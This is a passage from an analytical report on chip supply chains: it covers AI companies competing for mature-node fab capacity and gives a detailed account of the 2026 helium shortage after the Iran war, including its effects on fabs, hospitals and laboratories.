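Carmakers would face this competition only on some lines. AI companies would look for the most advanced fabs still running, at perhaps 12 to 28 nm, where some newer car chips are made. They would have little use for the 180 nm lines that make simpler microcontrollers and analog chips. AI companies would probably need a year or more to redesign their chips, so civilian buyers would have some time to secure long-term contracts of their own.

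| Condition | Civilians more likely to gain supply | Civilians more likely to lose supply |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Only leading-edge processor fabs | Memory, mature or packaging plants too |
| AI companies' orders | They cancel them | They keep them and store the parts |
| Redesign for older nodes | Too slow or too inefficient to be worthwhile | Good enough to justify buying older capacity |
| Other buyers | They buy only what they need | They all build up stocks at once |
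| Manufacturers | They switch lines to civilian products | They cut production to support prices |

Civilian supply would probably get worse in the first months as buyers hoarded chips, then improve as AI companies cancelled orders and production lines switched to civilian chips. It might tighten again later if processors designed for older nodes went into production. A large carmaker could get through the first months on its stocks and contracts, but a small maker of hospital pumps might run out of chips before supply improved.

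## The helium shortage of 2026: an input all chip plants share

Chip plants of every generation need helium, and they compete with hospitals for it. In March 2026 the war in Iran cut off about a third of the world's supply. By early November no chipmaker appears to have reported stopping a plant for lack of helium, despite some commentators' fears of closures, but US distributors had begun to ration the gas.

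### What fabs use helium for

In many chipmaking steps, a machine uses plasma, an electrically charged gas, to etch or coat a wafer in a near-vacuum. The plasma heats the wafer, and there is almost no air to carry the heat away, so the machine passes a thin stream of helium behind the wafer to carry the heat to a cooled plate. Helium suits this job because it conducts heat well and does not react with other substances. Technicians also use it to find tiny leaks in vacuum equipment because its atoms are very small.

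Both mature-node and leading-edge fabs need helium. One mature-node producer is Polar Semiconductor, which makes power chips and sensors in Minnesota. Its president, Surya Iyer, said that 40–50% of the machines in a fab use helium, in hundreds of production steps, according to Cailian Press' *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026). He said all the equipment would have to stop without it.

In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), the physicist Moses Chan says that another unreactive gas, such as neon, could be used instead of helium but might cost 10,000 times as much. Gavin Harper, who studies critical materials at the University of Birmingham, calls the lack of a replacement a "fundamental physical constraint" in Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026).

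Helium is also hard to store. Suppliers ship it as a liquid at about −269°C, and it slowly boils away. A container keeps it for about 45 days, according to SupplyChainBrain's *War Shortage of Helium Looms for Hi-Tech Manufacturers, Others*. Storing large amounts for longer requires underground caverns, which only a few gas companies have.

### A by-product of natural gas

Helium builds up inside the Earth and collects in the same pockets of rock as natural gas. Producers separate the two by cooling the mixture to very low temperatures (Fortune, 2026). They usually drill for the natural gas, so a higher helium price does little to raise production quickly. Qatar extracts helium while making liquefied natural gas (LNG) for export, so its helium production stops when its LNG plants do.

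Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*. The market once depended less on Qatar. The United States and Canada supplied three-quarters of the world's helium in 2010 but 46% in 2025, according to Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update*. The US government also sold its national helium reserve in 2024, after lawmakers decided to cut spending.

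Taiwan's dependence on Qatar grew especially fast. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Rare (or noble) gases include neon as well as helium. If Qatar supplied only helium, any neon Taiwan imported came from other countries, so Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium was probably even higher than 88%.

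### How the war cut off Qatari supply

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. On 2 March the state company QatarEnergy halted production at Ras Laffan, the industrial city where Qatar makes its LNG and helium. It declared force majeure, a legal notice that events beyond its control prevent it from delivering. Ships could not safely use the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, so Qatar could not have exported much helium even from undamaged plants.

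On 18 March missiles hit Ras Laffan. The strikes reduced Qatar's LNG capacity by 17% for up to five years and will cut its helium output by about 310 million cubic feet (8.8 million cubic metres) a year, according to Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure*. The lost helium is 14% of Qatar's exports but less than 5% of world production, so most of the shortage came from the halt in production and the closed strait, not from damage that would take years to repair.

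This supports helium consultant Phil Kornbluth's view, given in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026), that the shortage would likely end "tomorrow" if the strait opened. He is probably too optimistic about the speed, since experts cited in NPR's *The war in Iran is impacting Earth's supply of helium* (2026) thought deliveries could take weeks or months to return to normal after the conflict.

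The strait seemed close to reopening more than once. In April the United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire that depended on safe passage, according to TrendForce's *Decoding Impact* (2026). In late June Qatar was sending empty LNG carriers back through the strait. Yet in August few ships could leave the Gulf, according to Krugel's *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (2026). By October Qatar had restarted some helium production and a few more ships were making the risky journey, but traffic was still far below pre-war levels.

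By mid-March helium cost up to 50% more than before the war, and soon afterwards reported increases ranged from 40% to 100%. In October CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* (2026) reported that spot prices, which buyers without long-term contracts pay, had tripled. Cailian Press put spot prices at $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, below an earlier peak of more than $2,000.

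CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026), broadcast on 18 October, brought the shortage to a wide American audience. Five days later the US Energy Department declared helium a critical material, which gives producers better access to federal financing, according to CBS News' *U.S. designates helium a critical material following 60 Minutes report* (2026). One company plans a new plant in Wyoming, and start-ups are exploring for helium in Minnesota and the Southwest. These projects will not help soon, since many of the start-ups still need to raise money.

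### Asian chipmakers turn to the United States

By mid-July the United States had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). By October, US helium exports had risen 70% since the start of the war, according to Cailian Press. Some of this gas came from underground stores, so exports may not stay that high.

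Other governments kept more of their helium at home. China temporarily banned exports on 10 July. In *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East*, Hsiao (2026) interprets the ban as a sign that China did not expect the shortage to end quickly. China gets more than half of its own helium from Qatar, so it probably had little to sell abroad. Russia, another large producer, restricted exports to meet its military's needs, and Ukrainian attacks on Russian energy plants reduced supply further.

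The switch to US helium solved the immediate problem but left Asian chipmakers dependent on one country again (Wang 2026, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*). Wyoming produces about 20% of the world's helium. If an accident had stopped production there while Qatar's was offline, the world would have lost more than half its normal supply.

### Did any fab cut output?

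Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) predicted in April that production faced no immediate threat, which was more accurate than other, more alarming early forecasts. bne IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* warned that fabs would have to shut down if helium ran out. Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* named TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix as companies that might struggle to keep their lines running.

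Ten weeks into the war, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the industry's production or sales. He writes for chip executives and had predicted this result in March, but later reports support his finding. Petroni and Orru report in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that in June TSMC expected no significant impact, and Infineon and STMicroelectronics said their production was continuing normally. Wang reported at the end of July that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruptions. In November the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plant closing.

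Most of the evidence is companies' own statements, and companies have reason to reassure customers and investors. "No broad disruption" also doesn't rule out small ones, such as a fab postponing some work for a week. But a major stoppage would have been hard to hide from customers who were already complaining about late chips.

Nobody has published data on whether leading-edge or mature fabs got helium first. Companies of both kinds kept running. TSMC and SK Hynix, which make some of the most advanced chips, reported no lost output, and neither did Infineon, STMicroelectronics or UMC, which make mostly mature ones. The clearest sign of strain came from Polar, a small mature-node company, which said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. A buyer's size and contracts may matter more than its process node, but one company is weak evidence.

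### Why chipmakers could outbid other users

Helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip. GlobalFoundries, a large foundry for older nodes, expected that its efforts to secure supplies would reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026.

Suppose this whole cost came from helium and the company was paying twice the prewar price. Helium would then have cost 50 cents per $100 of sales before the war. Even at ten times the prewar price, the extra cost would be $4.50 per $100 of sales, which would hurt but be far cheaper than closing a fab. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of the rating agency Moody's told Petroni and Orru that this is why chip companies can outbid nearly all other users.

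Most large chipmakers also have long-term contracts, which protect them from spot prices but do not guarantee delivery. During the 2022 helium shortage, four of the five major suppliers declared force majeure and rationed their customers to 45–60% of normal, according to Physics Today's *Helium is again in short supply*. Maintenance at two of Qatar's three helium plants had made that shortage worse.

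Having several suppliers limits the damage. If a fab buys equal amounts from three companies and one of them cuts deliveries to 45–60% of normal, the fab loses 13–18% of its helium. If that company were its only supplier, it would lose 40–55%.

### Stocks and recycling

Reports differ on how much helium Asian chipmakers had in reserve. Karen Hui, of the Asia Pacific Foundation's critical minerals project, told Krugel that the big companies in Taiwan and South Korea tend to keep little. Moody's thought they had started the year with several months' supply, and South Korean companies reportedly had enough to last until at least June. SupplyChainBrain suggests that these figures probably include gas that suppliers had promised but not yet delivered, since liquid helium keeps for only about 45 days. Chipmakers would not have that part of the reserve if a supplier failed to deliver.

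The gas companies' caverns were a more dependable reserve. Linde, the world's largest industrial gas supplier, opened one in Texas in 2025 that can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet (about 85 million cubic metres). A full cavern could have replaced all of Qatar's production for about 16 months if Linde could have pumped the gas out fast enough, but Petroni and Orru do not say how much was in storage. Air Products, another supplier, said its own cavern had allowed it to keep serving customers.

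Some fabs also capture the helium they have used, purify it and use it again. TSMC recovers 80–90% of its helium this way, according to Hutcheson. The amount a fab has to buy is

helium bought = helium used × (1 − share recovered)

A fab that uses 100 units of helium a week and recovers 85 needs to buy only 15. A reserve that would last 30 days without recycling lasts 150 days at 80% recovery and 300 days at 90%, provided the fab can keep the gas from escaping.

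A fab that recycles helium still depends on its suppliers. If the fab in the example can buy only 10 units instead of 15, it must either raise its recovery rate from 85% to 90% or use a third less helium. The last few per cent are usually the hardest to recover. A fab that recycles nothing can make easier improvements, but it must first buy and install the equipment. Samsung has a recycling system and is investing to extend its use.

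### Hospitals, laboratories and other users

When one group of buyers gets all the helium it wants, everyone else has to absorb its share of the shortage. If *s* is the share of world supply that is missing and *c* is the share that chipmakers normally use, then

average cut for everyone else = *s* ÷ (1 − *c*)

Estimates of *c* differ. Krugel gives 10–15% for advanced chips, while Quinn-Barabanov says about a quarter of all helium goes to chip companies. The table uses 12.5% and 25%. Its middle row assumes that stored gas and extra US production replace more than half of the lost supply.

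| Missing share of world supply | Cut for others if chipmakers use 12.5% | Cut for others if chipmakers use 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (all Qatari helium) | 38% | 44% |
| 15% (partly replaced) | 17% | 20% |
| 5% (lasting damage only) | 6% | 7% |

Hospitals need helium mainly for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners. An MRI magnet works only at extremely low temperatures, and most scanners need about 1,500 litres of liquid helium to keep it cold, according to Imaging Technology News' *Helium Crisis Presents Potential MRI Challenges* (2026). Modern scanners lose little helium in normal use. But if the magnet warms up, the helium can boil off, and the hospital cannot use the scanner until someone refills it.

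The helium for a complete refill would cost roughly $23,000 to $47,000 at October's spot prices, before delivery and labour. Most hospitals with a scanner worth a million dollars or more could pay that. As with chips in 2022, a greater danger is that the supplier has none to sell. A hospital needs helium at unpredictable times and in small amounts, so it has less bargaining power than a fab that buys every week.

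There is little evidence so far of harm to patients. Imaging Technology News warned in June that the shortage could reduce access to scans, but it gave no figure for cancelled appointments, and its article promotes scanners that do not need helium. Protecting hospitals from emergencies would take little gas. If 1,000 scanners needed a complete refill in one year, they would use about 1.1 million cubic metres, or 0.6% of normal world production. Factories that build new scanners also need helium.

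Research laboratories depend on helium to cool their magnets and often have tight budgets. Physics Today's *Helium shortage has ended, at least for now* describes a researcher who cut his yearly gas bill from $100,000 to $10,000 with a machine that captures helium and turns it back into a liquid. The University of Idaho paid $110,000 for a similar machine. With the same savings, it would pay for itself in about 15 months, but a laboratory needs the money up front. Even with the machine, the university lost about 35 litres of helium to a leak in the cooling system.

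Helium is also used in optical fibre production, car airbags, rockets and leak tests at nuclear plants. Sellers of party balloons can accept a cut more easily than any of these users, so the shortage is less serious for everyone else if balloon sellers absorb more of it. Higher prices tend to make them buy less, but a balloon shop with plenty of customers may still outbid a laboratory on a fixed grant.

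### When a shared input spreads the harm

The helium shortage began with strikes on a natural gas complex and spread to hospitals and laboratories on other continents. Chip production withstood it because reserves and contracts kept fabs supplied until more American helium arrived. The switch took a few months, about as long as South Korean chipmakers had expected their supplies to last. If it had taken two years, even TSMC's recycling might not have been enough.

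Chipmakers also benefited because other helium users couldn't pay as much. If chipmakers use a quarter of the world's helium and can outbid all other users, supply can fall by 75% before they run short. Attacking helium production would therefore be a poor way to stop a rival from making AI chips, and it would harm other civilians long before it closed a leading-edge fab.

Chip plants can outbid other buyers, such as balloon sellers, for scarce helium. They can't do this for inputs that only they buy, such as lithography service or the light-sensitive coatings for wafers, so any shortage of these would fall entirely on the chip industry. Small mature-node fabs would probably run short first, as with ASML's spare parts.

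Outbidding other users works only if helium can cross borders. If the United States had banned helium exports in July, as China did, American hospitals and fabs would have had plenty, but Taiwan's fabs would have lost their new main supplier just months after losing Qatar. Taiwan's leading-edge and mature plants would have had to share the helium left in their tanks.
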